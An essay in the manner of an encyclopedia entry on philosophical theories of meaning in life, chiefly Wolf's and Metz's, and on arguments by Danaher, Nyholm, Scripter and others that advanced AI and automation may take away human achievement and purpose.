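# Meaning in life and human purpose after advanced AI

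## What makes a life meaningful: Wolf, Metz and their critics

Meaning in life is a value that an individual's life can have to a greater or lesser degree. People use the word when they admire how someone has lived, and also when their own life feels empty although nothing in particular has gone wrong. Aristotle wrote about the human function and Ecclesiastes discusses futility, both out of concern with what would make a life matter. The subject became its own field in analytic philosophy, the largely English-speaking tradition that proceeds by definitions and explicit arguments, only around the 1980s. A standard survey is Thaddeus Metz's *The Meaning of Life* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, published in 2007 and last revised in June 2026.

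Philosophers distinguish meaning *in* life, which an individual's life can have, from the meaning *of* life, which concerns whether the human species as a whole exists for some purpose. Someone can deny that humanity has a purpose and still think Nelson Mandela's life was very meaningful. Most analytic philosophers now study meaning in life, and they largely agree that it is good for its own sake and comes in degrees. Some hold that no life could have meaning without God or a soul, but that view has lost ground even among religious philosophers, many of whom now argue only that God would make more meaning possible. The theories that follow all assume that life can have meaning in a purely physical world.

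Meaning also differs from happiness. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give a person any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, while she floated in a tank with electrodes on her head. Life in the machine could be very happy, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, very few philosophers think it is likely to be meaningful. Meaning differs from moral rightness too. Making a scientific discovery or becoming an excellent dancer can add meaning to a person's life without making her a better person.

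The other standard example is Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever, only to watch it roll back down each time. Philosophers usually treat his life as a model of a meaningless one. His work achieves nothing and he hates it, and much of the debate is about which of these makes his life meaningless.

### Is caring enough?

In 1970 Richard Taylor imagined that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him love rolling stones more than anything else. The stone still rolls back, but Taylor thought that Sisyphus now had a good existence. This is the plainest form of subjectivism, the view that what makes a life meaningful depends only on the person's own attitudes, such as caring or wanting. Harry Frankfurt, probably the most influential subjectivist, held that a life has meaning just to the extent that the person cares about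 or loves something.

Part of subjectivism's appeal is that it doesn't have to explain how a symphony or a scientific theory could have worth apart from anyone's valuing it. It also fits some familiar observations: a meaningful life seems to be one in which a person is true to herself, people often find meaning in work that absorbs them, and what gives one person a reason to get up in the morning may not motivate another. Subjectivism was the dominant view in the middle of the twentieth century, but it lost that position in the century's last quarter, when philosophers became more willing to defend claims about objective value by appeal to considered judgments about cases.

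Subjectivism does worst when tested against particular cases. Critics have imagined people who devote themselves to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on their head, to long-distance spitting, or to collecting a big ball of string. If caring about something is enough to give life meaning, these lives could be very meaningful. Taylor himself later changed his view. Metz (2011), in *The good, the true, and the beautiful*, quotes him as holding that a meaningful life is a creative one, which would imply that even a contented Sisyphus's life has no meaning.

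### Wolf: loving what is worth loving

Objectivism is the view that a life gains meaning at least partly from things whose worth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. The best-known version, in Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), also gives attitudes a large role. Wolf begins with ordinary motives, such as those that lead her to spend a depressing hour in a cramped hospital room visiting her brother, or to stay up all night sewing her daughter a butterfly costume. She doesn't think these things are best for her or that duty demands them. She does them for what she calls reasons of love, a phrase Frankfurt also used. Such reasons can also involve things other than people, as when a philosopher keeps reworking an article long after it has stopped doing her any good, because she wants the argument to be sound.

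Frankfurt and Wolf both connect reasons of love with meaning, but they disagree about whether what we love must be worthy of love. Wolf thinks love can be misplaced, as when a woman gives up her career, home and friends for a man who everyone else can see isn't worth it.

Wolf then argues that the popular advice to find your passion is partly right. Doing what one loves brings a feeling of fulfillment that differs from ordinary pleasure. A roller coaster is fun but not fulfilling, while training for a triathlon or nursing a sick friend can be fulfilling and also miserable for long stretches. People accept the misery, which suggests that they value fulfillment highly. But if only the feeling mattered, its source would be irrelevant, and a woman whose world revolved around her goldfish could have as good a life as anyone.

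Many readers will hesitate there, though perhaps only because they are reluctant to judge other people. So Wolf returns to Taylor's drugged Sisyphus, whom she calls Sisyphus Fulfilled. His task no longer bores him, but it is as futile as before. Something desirable still seems to be missing from his life. Since his life already feels as good to him as it can, Wolf concludes that what is missing must be objective.

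Wolf also asks whether the drug has done him any good at all. She can think of only two ways it could make him find stone-rolling fulfilling. It could delude him into seeing something in the task that isn't there, or it could dull him so that he no longer notices how pointless the task is. She finds delusion more plausible, because finding something fulfilling already involves seeing it as good in some independent way. This is the most important step in the argument because, if it is right, even the feeling of fulfilment that subjectivists rely on includes a judgement of worth that can be false.

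A second piece of popular advice, to join something larger than yourself, suggests what kind of worth is needed. Wolf takes it to mean that the object's value should have a source outside oneself. She doesn't read "larger" literally, because a parent who devotes her life to one disabled child serves someone whose value is equal to her own. A single needy person therefore qualifies. Philosophy and basketball do too, because whatever value they have does not depend on one person's interest in them. Wolf suggests, more tentatively, that an activity is a better candidate for giving meaning if it is useful, and also if it is challenging enough to develop a person's abilities. The value must also be in some proportion to the effort, so a goldfish's comfort may be worth something, but hardly enough to justify devoting a human life to it.

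For Wolf, the thing a person loves must itself be worth loving, and the person must see something of its worth. It is not enough that a life is fulfilling and also serves something of independent value. Suppose Sisyphus loves rolling his stone and, without his knowing it, the rolling scares off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby town and spread disease. His life meets both conditions, but if he cares nothing about the town, Wolf sees no more reason to call it meaningful than if there were no vultures.

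The last condition is that a person must create, protect, promote, honour or otherwise affirm a good thing, not just admire it from a distance. Together, these conditions make up fitting fulfillment, the view that meaning comes from loving things worthy of love and actively engaging with them. Wolf's slogan is that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". She argues that people have reason to want such a life because they can't help sometimes looking at themselves from outside, and they want what they see to be worth something from that viewpoint. They also want not to be alone, and anyone who works at something of independent value belongs, at least notionally, to a community of people who could appreciate it.

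### Who decides what is worthy?

An obvious objection is that someone, probably a professor, would have to decide which pursuits are worthwhile. Wolf replies that no one in particular decides. She says ethicists have no special expertise in this, and that anyone may ask what is worthwhile, though people will answer better if they pool their experience and treat every verdict as provisional. She expects that almost anything many people have valued over a long time really is valuable, but she is less sure about lawn-mower racing and speed-eating contests. Her reply deals well enough with the charge of snobbery, because a question can have better and worse answers even if no one has the authority to settle it.

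It does less to address the philosophical worry about what this worth could consist in. Wolf rejects the idea that a thing has value if a community values it, because if one person can be mistaken, so can five thousand. She prefers, but doesn't accept, the idea that a thing has value if a perceptive and well-informed judge would value it. If the judge's response makes the thing valuable, it is hard to see why an imaginary person's approval should create value when a real person's doesn't. If the judge merely detects the value, nobody has yet explained what the judge is detecting. Wolf concludes that the objectivity of value is an unsolved problem.

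Some subjectivists accept that the hair-counter's life can be meaningful. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, set stricter conditions on the attitude that gives life meaning. Frans Svensson requires a desire that is part of the person's identity and that she takes to make her life worth continuing. Cheshire Calhoun requires a judgment that one has good reason to value the thing for its own sake. Such conditions would exclude most idle enthusiasms without appealing to any mysterious objective value.

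The second proposal comes close to conceding Wolf's point, though. A woman who judges that she has good reason to play the cello doesn't think that her judgment supplies the reason. David Wiggins made the general point that the will "craves objective reasons" and often could not go forward unless it thought it had them. This tells us how people value things, but it doesn't show that the reasons exist. John Mackie held that ordinary value judgments do include a claim to objectivity and that all such claims are false. A follower of Mackie could accept every one of Wolf's intuitions about Sisyphus and conclude that nobody's life has meaning. Wolf has a strong case that people who care about meaning already assume that some things have objective worth, but a much weaker case that this assumption is correct.

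### Metz: reason directed at what is fundamental

Wolf leaves the list of worthy objects open and doesn't try to say what they share. Metz tries to do so in a 2011 article, starting from lives that nearly everyone would call meaningful, those of a stereotyped Mother Teresa, Mandela, Darwin, Einstein, Dostoyevsky and Picasso. He looks for a single property behind the traditional trio of the good, the true and the beautiful, which here mean moral achievement, intellectual reflection and artistic creation.

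Metz finds a counterexample or a gap in each of seven earlier answers. Close attention to real things isn't enough for meaning, because one can attend closely to a navel. Creativity isn't required, because changing bandages can be meaningful without being especially original. His own answer, the fundamentality theory, is that great meaning comes from directing one's reason positively, and in a substantial way, towards the fundamental conditions of human existence. "Positively" covers acts such as producing, protecting, revealing and respecting. A condition is fundamental if it causes or explains much else about human life.

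That is different from merely being necessary. Human beings exist only because no asteroid has wiped them out, but the absence of an asteroid accounts for very little about how they live. Metz applies the idea to each member of the trio:

- **The good.** People's capacity to make their own decisions accounts for much of how their lives go. Mandela's fight against apartheid supported that capacity on a vast scale. Trimming people's toenails, however welcome, hardly touches it.
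- **The true.** Darwin's account of evolution explains a great many other facts about human beings. A well-supported theory of which personal advertisements get the most replies explains almost nothing else.
- **The beautiful.** Picasso's *Guernica* is about war and death, which shape much of human experience. A novel about dust would have a theme just as universal, and a shallow one.

The word "substantial" also excludes cases that require little of the person. An heir who writes a cheque to Oxfam supports other people's agency without exercising much of his own, and knowing that two and two make four engages a basic truth with no effort. Metz considers, as an optional refinement, a further condition that the person must make some advance on the past, for instance by discovering a new theory and not just understanding an old one.

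The 2011 formula covered only great meaning. Metz's 2013 book *Meaning in Life* extended the theory to degrees of meaning in any human life and added several clauses. Stephen Kershnar quotes the full version in his 2014 review, *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*. On this version, a life has more meaning the more the person uses reason to support fundamental conditions, or to oppose what threatens them, without degrading anyone. It also has more meaning if its worse parts bring about better ones later, so that the whole makes a compelling and ideally original story. It loses meaning the more the person works against fundamental conditions. Metz's own summary, in *Reconsidering Meaning in Life*, a collection edited by Masahiro Morioka (2015), gives more examples of fundamental conditions: space-time and gravity for the human environment, communication and labour for the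 development of the species, and character for how a particular person lives.

Wolf and Metz agree about most lives but disagree about a hypothetical Mother Teresa who tends the sick for decades and feels only boredom. Wolf says it is unclear whether valuable work adds any meaning to the lives of people it does not fulfill. Metz thinks Mother Teresa's work would add some meaning to her life, and would add more if she took pride in it or identified with it. He even counts her boredom partly in her favour, because it takes strength of will to carry on through the stench and the screaming. Pure objectivists, who are mostly consequentialists and judge by results, go further and give feelings no part in constituting meaning. They would presumably say that Sisyphus's life gains meaning if his stone-rolling happens to keep vultures away from a nearby community.

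Metz's view is more plausible in this case. It is odd to tell someone who has eased thousands of deaths that her life may have had no meaning because she did not enjoy the work. Wolf's view does better with the alienated assembly-line worker, who knows the product is useful but still reasonably feels that something is missing. Metz can say only that the worker's life has less meaning than it might have.

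A subtler difference between Wolf and Metz concerns basketball, which Wolf can easily count as a source of meaning. *Meaning as a Distinct and Fundamental Value* (Metz, 2014) also lists achievement in sport among the typical displays of meaningfulness, but it is hard to say which fundamental condition of human existence basketball engages.

### Kershnar's attack on Metz

Kershnar admired the book but thought its central theory mistaken for two reasons. The first is that there may be no such value as meaning. Philosophers already recognise intrinsic value, which a thing has because of its internal properties, and objective-list goods, such as knowledge or virtue, which make a person's life go better regardless of whether they bring pleasure or satisfy desires. What Metz calls meaning seems to Kershnar to be one of these under a new name.

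Metz answers that meaning can depend on things outside a life. Digging a ditch to help one's community means more if the ditch actually helps. Meaning can also come from giving up one's own good, as when someone surrenders a place in a lifeboat. He argues that something that can be worth dying for is not just another component of well-being. In *Meaning in Life Does Not Exist and Would Not Focus on Rationality*, Kershnar replies by imagining two identical men digging identical ditches. One ditch helps people, and the other, through a freak chain of events, breeds malaria that birds carry to another continent. He can't see why the second man's life should have less meaning. He adds that the willingness to sacrifice shown in the lifeboat may itself be an objective-list good, a kind of virtue, even though it can leave a person worse off overall.

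Kershnar may well be right that meaning is one item on the list of objective goods, but less follows from this than he suggests. People can still ask what it takes to have meaning, and Wolf and Metz still give rival answers.

The other objection is more serious. Kershnar compares a peasant woman in a Jewish shtetl with her great-granddaughter, a Harvard philosopher and superb violinist. The peasant accepts whatever her rabbi tells her, and her life is full of love, laughter, family and tradition. Her great-granddaughter has much less of all four. Kershnar thinks that the peasant's life has more meaning, and that this is incompatible with a theory centred on reason.

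Metz isn't sure about the ranking, but he insists that the theory gives the peasant's life a decent amount of meaning. He uses "reason" to include any attitude that a person can adjust in light of what she understands. Loving someone, on his account, means imagining what it is like to be her, sharing her joys and troubles, and acting for her sake. Deep love is directed at her character, which is fundamental to how she lives, so it counts as reason directed at a fundamental condition. Kershnar replies that small children and chimpanzees also love, though nobody would call them very rational, and that geniuses do not love better than other people.

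Metz denies that chimpanzees love in anything like the full sense, and he may be right. The remark about geniuses is harder to answer, since on his theory more sophisticated reasoning adds more meaning. If Metz broadens "reason", his theory can cover more of ordinary life, but it explains less. Wolf doesn't need to broaden the term because her account starts with love.

### Does meaning require doing something?

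Philosophers still do not agree on a single theory. Michael Hauskeller published a book-length defence of subjectivism as recently as 2025. Objectivists have not converged on even a few accounts of what worthy things have in common, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists more than ten.

Nearly all the objectivist accounts, however, assume that a person gets meaning by exercising agency, whether by acting, choosing, deliberating or at least seeing things in a certain way. Wolf requires active engagement. Metz says that wishing others well and being glad when they get help would not be enough for great meaning, because one must do a lot of the helping oneself. Critics have recently challenged this assumption about agency.

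Aribiah Attoe, drawing on African philosophy, argued in 2024 that being loved, rather than loving, can give a life some meaning, and Joshua Seachris has made a similar case. If they are right, the life of a woman too ill to do anything for anyone could still have meaning because her family loves her. In 2025 Lucas Scripter defended mere rest as a source of meaning, which contradicts Wolf, who describes lying on the beach on a beautiful day as a deep pleasure that nobody would naturally call fulfilling.

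The argument about being loved is the more serious of the two for Wolf and Metz. A defender of agency can often redescribe rest as something a person does, by choosing to stop or by savouring the quiet. Being loved is much harder to redescribe that way, since the love is somebody else's act. Wolf and Metz could reply that being loved makes a person's life better without making it more meaningful, as good health does. This distinction may be real or just a way of saving the theory, depending on how firmly one separates meaning from the other things that make a life go well, an issue Kershnar's first objection raised.

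## How automation could take achievement away from people

Wolf and Metz both tie meaning to what a person does, so machines that do it instead are a problem for both. John Danaher, who teaches law in Galway and writes on the philosophy of technology, developed this worry in his 2017 article *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* Danaher welcomes a post-work society, where people no longer need to do paid work, because they would regain what he calls "authorial control" over their lives. But he worries that the technology that could free people from work might also take away much of what they would have done with their freedom.

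### The severance argument

As Hauskeller (2017) set it out in *John Danaher on Technological Unemployment and the Meaning of Life*, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A life has meaning to the extent that the person living it brings about objectively good states of affairs, by contributing to the good, the true or the beautiful.
2. Machines able enough to make work unnecessary will not stop at unpleasant jobs. They will also be better than people at discovering things and at solving moral and social problems.
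3. Once that happens, people will have little reason to do these things themselves. They will mostly watch and enjoy the benefits.
4. So automation threatens to cut people off from much of what could make their lives meaningful.

The result is severance, the breaking of the link between what people do and the valuable outcomes in the world. Danaher also considers the subjectivist version of the worry, that without the pressure of work people would drift into boredom. He thinks this is easier to fix, for instance with apps that supply goals and rewards. But he shares the common intuition that a happy Sisyphus still lacks meaning, so he doesn't think contentment is enough for a meaningful life.

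The second premise was mostly a forecast in 2017. Danaher pointed out that science increasingly relies on algorithms to draw conclusions from very large data sets, and he imagined machines working out the fairest way to distribute scarce resources. The forecast about knowledge has held up well. On 23 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an open problem since the 1970s about why one function of a table of numbers is so much harder to calculate than a similar one. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported both in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

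For ordinary jobs there is some survey evidence. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared 417 occupations. For each one they took the share of workers who were satisfied with their job and the share who said their work made the world a better place, and averaged the two. The answers came from 2.7 million people whom the pay-data company Payscale surveyed between 2013 and 2015. The researchers then set this index against two estimates of exposure to automation:

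| Estimate of exposure | Difference in the index between no exposure and full exposure | Variation between jobs that exposure accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | about 17 percentage points lower | 27% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | about 5 percentage points higher | 1% |

In 2013, the jobs that looked easiest to automate were clearly the less satisfying and meaningful ones. By 2023, that pattern had disappeared. O'Neill and colleagues say it may even have reversed, but the new relationship accounts for only 1% of the variation, which is close to none. It is safer to conclude that teachers and therapists no longer seem protected from automation, as they once did.

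The comparison also uses the same old survey answers both times, so it can't show whether any job has become less meaningful. And the two estimates measure different things. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over an occupation. Tyna Eloundou and her colleagues estimated the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model, with suitable software, could help a person do in half the time or less. A teacher who uses a language model to mark essays twice as fast still has her job, and may like it better.

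Danaher thought that games, hobbies and the arts were less exposed because it was "less clear" that automation would produce better outcomes there. His reason is much stronger for games than for art. A chess player wants to play chess, and a program that plays better doesn't do that for her. The case for art depends partly on machines being unable to make better art, which is a riskier assumption. Even so, Danaher did not think these activities would be enough, because a life that contributed to beauty but no longer to truth or goodness seemed "more impoverished" to him.

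### Can people find meaning in what machines do?

Danaher himself didn't think severance was inevitable, because he thought people might avoid it by merging with their machines. Hauskeller replies that they wouldn't need to merge with machines to avoid it.

Hauskeller replies, in part, that unemployment is so bad now because people who lose their jobs usually also lose income and social standing, and have a lot of empty time they never learned to fill. In a post-work society, he argues, everyone would be in the same position and nobody would be poor. He adds that the idle rich don't seem to lead less meaningful lives than anyone else, and that most people find a way to cope with retirement.

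This is reasonable, but, as Hauskeller recognises, it does not address Danaher's main concern that there may be nothing valuable left to do. The lives of the rich are weak evidence on that point because they have still had valuable things to do. Darwin, for example, never needed a salary, but the origin of species was still an open question when he began working on it.

Hauskeller also notes that very few people have ever cured a disease or solved a great human problem, and surely some of the rest have led meaningful lives. He thinks the kind of knowledge that gives life meaning involves understanding, which people don't gain just because a machine has processed information correctly. Most importantly, he denies that meaning belongs only to those who act: "Meaning is not the prerogative of agents." People can find meaning in reading a book someone else wrote, or in swimming in a sea that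 nobody made, and he suggests they could also find it in the achievements of machines.

He may be right that they can. Reading a difficult proof takes thought, so Wolf could count it as active engagement and Metz as reason directed at the truth. But the reader doesn't get everything the discoverer had. Hauskeller gives good reasons to think some meaning would survive severance, but weaker reasons to think little would be lost.

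### Achievement among the five threats

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, widened the argument to five threats that automating technologies pose to human flourishing:

- They block human achievement.
- They make the world more opaque and encourage a kind of superstition about technology.
- They distract people and monopolise their attention.
- They manipulate and dominate people, which undermines their autonomy.
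- They turn people into moral patients, who receive well-being passively and no longer bring about change.

The last threat is the most general, and lost achievement is probably the clearest case of it. The other three can each make achievement harder. A person who doesn't understand a system can't competently direct what it produces. If her attention keeps wandering, she won't put in the years that difficult projects take, and if someone is manipulating her, the goals she reaches may not be her own. Better design could in principle remove these three problems, but it would not restore achievement, because a perfectly transparent machine that manipulated no one could still find the cure first.

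### The achievement gap

In 2021 Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm made a narrower argument about paid work. They drew on Wolf's account of meaning and Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement to propose four conditions for judging how much of an achievement something is.

Danaher and Nyholm weigh four conditions together, rather than treating them as a checklist, to judge whether something is an achievement. The first is the value of the result, which must at least not be bad. The person must also have played a significant part in causing it, and not by luck, so a lottery winner has not achieved her wealth. The effort or time the person put in matters too. A professional runner may find a marathon easier than a beginner does, but she has spent years training for it. Finally, the action should be voluntary, although someone who finished a marathon at gunpoint would still have achieved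 something.

If a machine takes over a whole job, the worker plainly loses whatever achievements came with it. Danaher and Nyholm are more interested in workers who stay on and collaborate with machines, as their supervisors, as maintenance staff or as people who carry out their instructions. They argue that automation can weaken three of the four conditions even then:

- Value: maintenance workers support the valuable activity without performing it, like a band's road crew. Workers who follow a machine's instructions have no room for creativity.
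- Causal contribution: the machine now does much of what used to connect the worker with the product. Even supervisors can lose this connection. The engineers behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not choose its winning moves.
- Cost: saving human effort is usually the point of automation. It can also add burdens, such as longer hours for an Uber driver, but these are often arbitrary and don't make the result more impressive.

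Voluntariness changes least. Automation may leave people with fewer jobs to choose from, but many workers never had much choice.

Danaher and Nyholm present the achievement gap as the reverse of a better-known problem, the responsibility gap, which arises when an autonomous machine causes harm and no human is properly to blame. In an achievement gap, no human can claim a valuable result as an achievement because machines did the work that mattered. According to *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024), Daniel Tigard denies that the two problems have the same structure, though he accepts that workers may miss chances to achieve something. The problems differ considerably in practice, because a patient cured by a machine has nothing to complain about, unlike a victim of harm who may have nobody to hold to account.

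### Who found the algorithm?

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest total length of cable that would join a group of towns. For decades computer scientists had wanted a method that finds it in linear time, meaning the work grows only in proportion to the size of the network, without relying on random choices. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one. Aaronson reported that they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

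The algorithm is clearly valuable. The three added a version that people can trust and follow, which is also valuable, though it isn't what the field had been waiting for. Their contribution was real and owed nothing to luck, but by their own account it did not include the main ideas. Checking a proof like this can be hard, but it takes far less effort than years of searching with no guarantee that an answer exists. Nothing suggests that anyone forced them to do the work.

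Khanna, Putterman and Song achieved something and were honest about what it was, but the discovery itself is not their achievement. It isn't obviously OpenAI's either, since building a model that finds an algorithm is different from finding the algorithm, just as AlphaGo's designers did not themselves beat Lee Sedol. This looks like a large achievement gap.

Danaher and Nyholm suggest four ways to respond to such gaps, but they doubt most of them. Employers could emphasize other things that give work meaning, such as autonomy, skill and the company of colleagues. But that may be little comfort if a person's contribution has become trivial, and an automated workplace may have fewer colleagues. Companies could also keep some work for people, such as carving designs on machine-made furniture. That works only if customers want the human contribution, and they don't want it in products such as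 algorithms.

People could also think of achievement as belonging to teams. Then the three authors might share the credit with OpenAI's engineers and with every mathematician whose work the model learned from, though each would get only a little of it. The remaining option is to look for achievement outside paid work, in sport, art or family projects. Danaher and Nyholm suspect that this may be the ultimate solution, but they admit that machines could create achievement gaps there too.

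### Does automation take away more than it gives?

Scripter accepts a weak version of the thesis, that automation will open some achievement gaps. He doubts the strong version, that people will have fewer chances overall to achieve things at work. The strong version would follow only if automation removed more opportunities than it created, and he thinks Danaher and Nyholm haven't shown that it will.

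Scripter's main example is a rural doctor with a program that diagnoses cancer as well as a specialist does. The specialist's skill, which took years to learn, now matters less. But diagnosis is meant to heal people, and many ordinary doctors can now save patients they would have lost. He calls this "achievement spread". He also describes "achievement swaps", in which automating one task frees time for others that people can take pride in. An economist told him that statistical software had replaced tedious calculation with more enjoyable, equally skilled work on models. Cash machines similarly gave bank tellers more time to advise customers.

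Scripter considers the objection that healing is no achievement if it is easy. He agrees that medicine might stop being an achievement if a gadget let anyone cure any illness with the touch of a finger. But he expects a doctor's other tasks to stay difficult after a machine takes over diagnosis, at least in the near and middle term.

On his account, spread is most likely when the automated task serves some larger aim, the rest of the job remains challenging and the workers aren't competing with one another. Medicine fits this well, but the spanning tree paper doesn't, because the model did the central task and left the supporting ones to people.

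Swaps depend on a similar condition. Scripter quotes a 2023 survey of AI and meaning in life by Nyholm and Markus Rüther, who say that AI can add meaning if it takes over less meaningful activities and frees people for better ones. But AI must also leave the better ones alone, and Danaher's second premise was that machines will take those over too. Scripter has therefore found a serious weakness in the 2021 argument about jobs, and he says that only empirical research can show how the gains and losses will balance. His examples are much weaker against the 2017 argument, which was about a world where machines do nearly everything better than people.

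Sebastian Knell and Rüther argued in 2023 that in such a world people could not get meaning even from trying, at least at work. A person can't rationally set out to produce a valuable result if she knows that machines have left her no real chance of contributing to it. They call this a striving gap. It would be a problem for meaning at work even if, as some theories hold, good intentions matter more than success.

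### Is achievement the right thing to worry about?

One of Danaher and Nyholm's examples is an Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route that an algorithm has planned. Scripter thinks they have misdescribed what she loses, because choosing a path between the shelves was never much of an achievement. If difficulty is what makes something an achievement, as Bradford holds, her hours of fast physical work may be as much of an achievement as before.

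The worker has lost control over the work. In the studies Scripter cites, scanners direct workers to their next location, managers track their pace in real time, and workers fear that the system will get them fired. He calls this loss of control an autonomy gap. A manager who mistakes it for a lack of achievement may offer prizes to the fastest workers and leave the surveillance in place.

Scripter is probably right about the warehouse, but loss of autonomy can't explain every case. Khanna, Putterman and Song were presumably free to work on whatever they liked, and they still did not find the algorithm.

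W. Jared Parmer, whom Scripter mentions only briefly, made a more radical criticism in 2023, arguing that achievement isn't what makes work meaningful. An achievement has to be something a person can finish. A nurse can finish restoring a patient to health, but nursing has no end point, and nurses keep revising their idea of what good nursing is. Parmer holds that the most meaningful work consists of open-ended practices like nursing, and that a particular success matters because it is part of the practice.

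This makes the spanning tree case look less bleak. Checking and clarifying proofs has always been part of mathematics, so the three authors were taking part in the practice even though the main ideas came from a machine. But Parmer also claims that the most meaningful work cannot be automated, because a machine can take over a procedure only if someone has defined the steps. That is hard to believe now, since nobody defined in advance the steps that led GPT-6.2 Astra to its ideas.

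Parmer's view faces another difficulty because it requires a meaningful practice to do some good as well as engage the person. Mathematicians can go on doing mathematics, but if machines answer every question that anyone needs answered, it becomes less clear what good the mathematicians' work does. Parmer could reply that some human needs, such as community and care, never go away. Nursing may then be safer than mathematics, provided that patients need another person to care for them.

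## Danaher's two remedies: merging with machines or living by games

Danaher worries about lost achievement, but he doesn't want to slow automation down, because he thinks paid work is bad for people and they should welcome its end. He bases this view on two claims in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019).

In his structural badness thesis, Danaher criticizes the system of markets, contracts and welfare rules in which jobs exist. He accepts that many people like their jobs, and he doesn't claim they are deluded. He argues that taking a job usually makes sense for each person, but when everyone does so the result is bad for most workers. Employers hold arbitrary power over them, jobs become less secure, pay becomes more unequal, and the effort to stay employable takes over their free time. Danaher thinks technology is making all of this worse, for instance through surveillance.

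That alone would only be a reason to reform work, so he adds the opportunity cost thesis, that people could live better without work. With a basic income or something similar, they could pursue whatever they thought worthwhile.

Machines able to end work would also threaten to cut people off from sources of meaning outside it. Danaher calls this the paradox of desirable automation. In *Automation and Utopia*, he considers two responses, the Cyborg Utopia and the Virtual Utopia.

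### Merging with machines

In 2017 Danaher favoured integration, in which people become more like machines so that they can keep making discoveries and helping others. They might join their bodies to machines, for instance through a brain-computer implant, or come to depend on their devices so closely that person and device work as one system. The philosopher Andy Clark thinks human beings have always been cyborgs in this looser sense.

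By 2019 Danaher had come to see integration as uncertain and conservative. It is uncertain because the technology may arrive too late, or never. In an interview for FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, he compared implants to the drugs that philosophers once expected to enhance human abilities but that have brought only minor improvements. Implants would also have to improve as fast as the machines they competed with, and that looks harder now that an AI model can supply the main ideas for a long-sought algorithm.

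Merging with machines is conservative because it would preserve work and the other things people now find meaningful. Workers who could match the machines would be employable again, and they would compete for implants as they now compete for degrees. Danaher guessed that the typical cyborg worker would be in a warehouse, wearing a powered frame to lift things faster.

This second objection will persuade only people who already think work is structurally bad. A scientist who mainly wants to go on discovering things won't mind that the remedy also lets her keep her job. The uncertainty is a better reason to look for another remedy.

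Danaher hasn't rejected cyborgs altogether. He admires Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist with an antenna in his skull that lets him hear colours, because Harbisson is exploring a new kind of experience rather than trying to outperform a machine.

### What "virtual" means, and what a game is

In Danaher's "Virtual Utopia", a virtual activity is one in which people knowingly follow rules that someone made up, and in which the stakes are fairly low. Living there need not mean wearing a headset. A game played on a wooden board can be virtual in this sense, and people can have real conversations and friendships inside a computer simulation. Most of life mixes virtual and real elements. Danaher thinks the historian Yuval Noah Harari applies the idea too broadly when he describes religion as a virtual reality game in which believers score points to reach heaven, because believers don't think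 they are playing.

His account of games comes from the philosopher Bernard Suits, whose dialogue *The Grasshopper* imagines a utopia where machines do all the productive work and people only play. Suits's definition has three parts:

- **The prelusory goal** is a result that one can describe without mentioning the game. In golf it is getting a ball into a hole.
- **The constitutive rules** rule out the most efficient way of reaching that goal. A golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in.
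- **The lusory attitude** is the players' willingness to accept those rules.

A game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no higher purpose and the players know this. It may build character or be beautiful to watch, but any further good it does is accidental. This condition excludes pointless jobs. An office worker's tasks may achieve nothing, but she needs the salary, so having the job is not trivial. Players of a trivial game can still make real friends, learn real skills and suffer real disappointments.

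Chess is the best test of this, because no human player can now compete with the best programs. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. People still play, and a player who secretly consults a program during a tournament is cheating, which in Suits's terms is like carrying a golf ball to the hole.

But even chess has lost some of its room for discovery, though the skill and the contest have survived better. A grandmaster who found a new opening idea used to know something nobody else knew. Now a program can usually find the same idea, or refute it, in moments.

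Danaher expects people to play different games. He borrows from Robert Nozick the idea of a meta-utopia, in which people who disagree about the best life can build and join the communities they prefer. Nozick thought a minimal state could provide this. Danaher suggests that computer simulations might do it better, because they don't run out of land and make it easier to keep hostile communities apart. People would still have families and friends, and could still help their neighbours.

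### Three arguments for a life of games

Danaher's first argument for a world of games is about craft. A craftsperson spends years mastering a skill and cares about doing it well for its own sake. His examples include a furniture-maker and a chess master. He follows Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that virtues make sense only within particular activities, so a person can be a courageous soldier or a courageous footballer but not courageous in general. Almost any activity can be a craft if people take it seriously, it isn't wicked, and it has some place in a wider culture. The need to earn money distorts craft by forcing people to cut corners and think about their competitors, and a world of games would remove that pressure.

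This works better for chess than for furniture. The standards of good chess come from within the game, whereas a good chair has to be comfortable to sit on. A maker whose chairs nobody needs is free from the market, but she has also lost one of the main tests of her skill.

The second argument draws on *The Human Condition* (1958), where Hannah Arendt divided human activity into three kinds. Labour keeps bodies alive, work builds a lasting world of objects, and action means doing something new among other people. Arendt ranked action highest and labour lowest, and complained that modern life turns every end into a means to something else. Danaher thinks games can reverse this, because players invent new moves and new games in front of their peers, and nothing they do has to be useful. Players would also have more time for politics.

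Danaher puts little weight on this argument because it won't persuade anyone who rejects Arendt's ranking. The point about politics is also a problem for him. Politics isn't trivial, so people who devote their free time to it have not withdrawn into a world of games.

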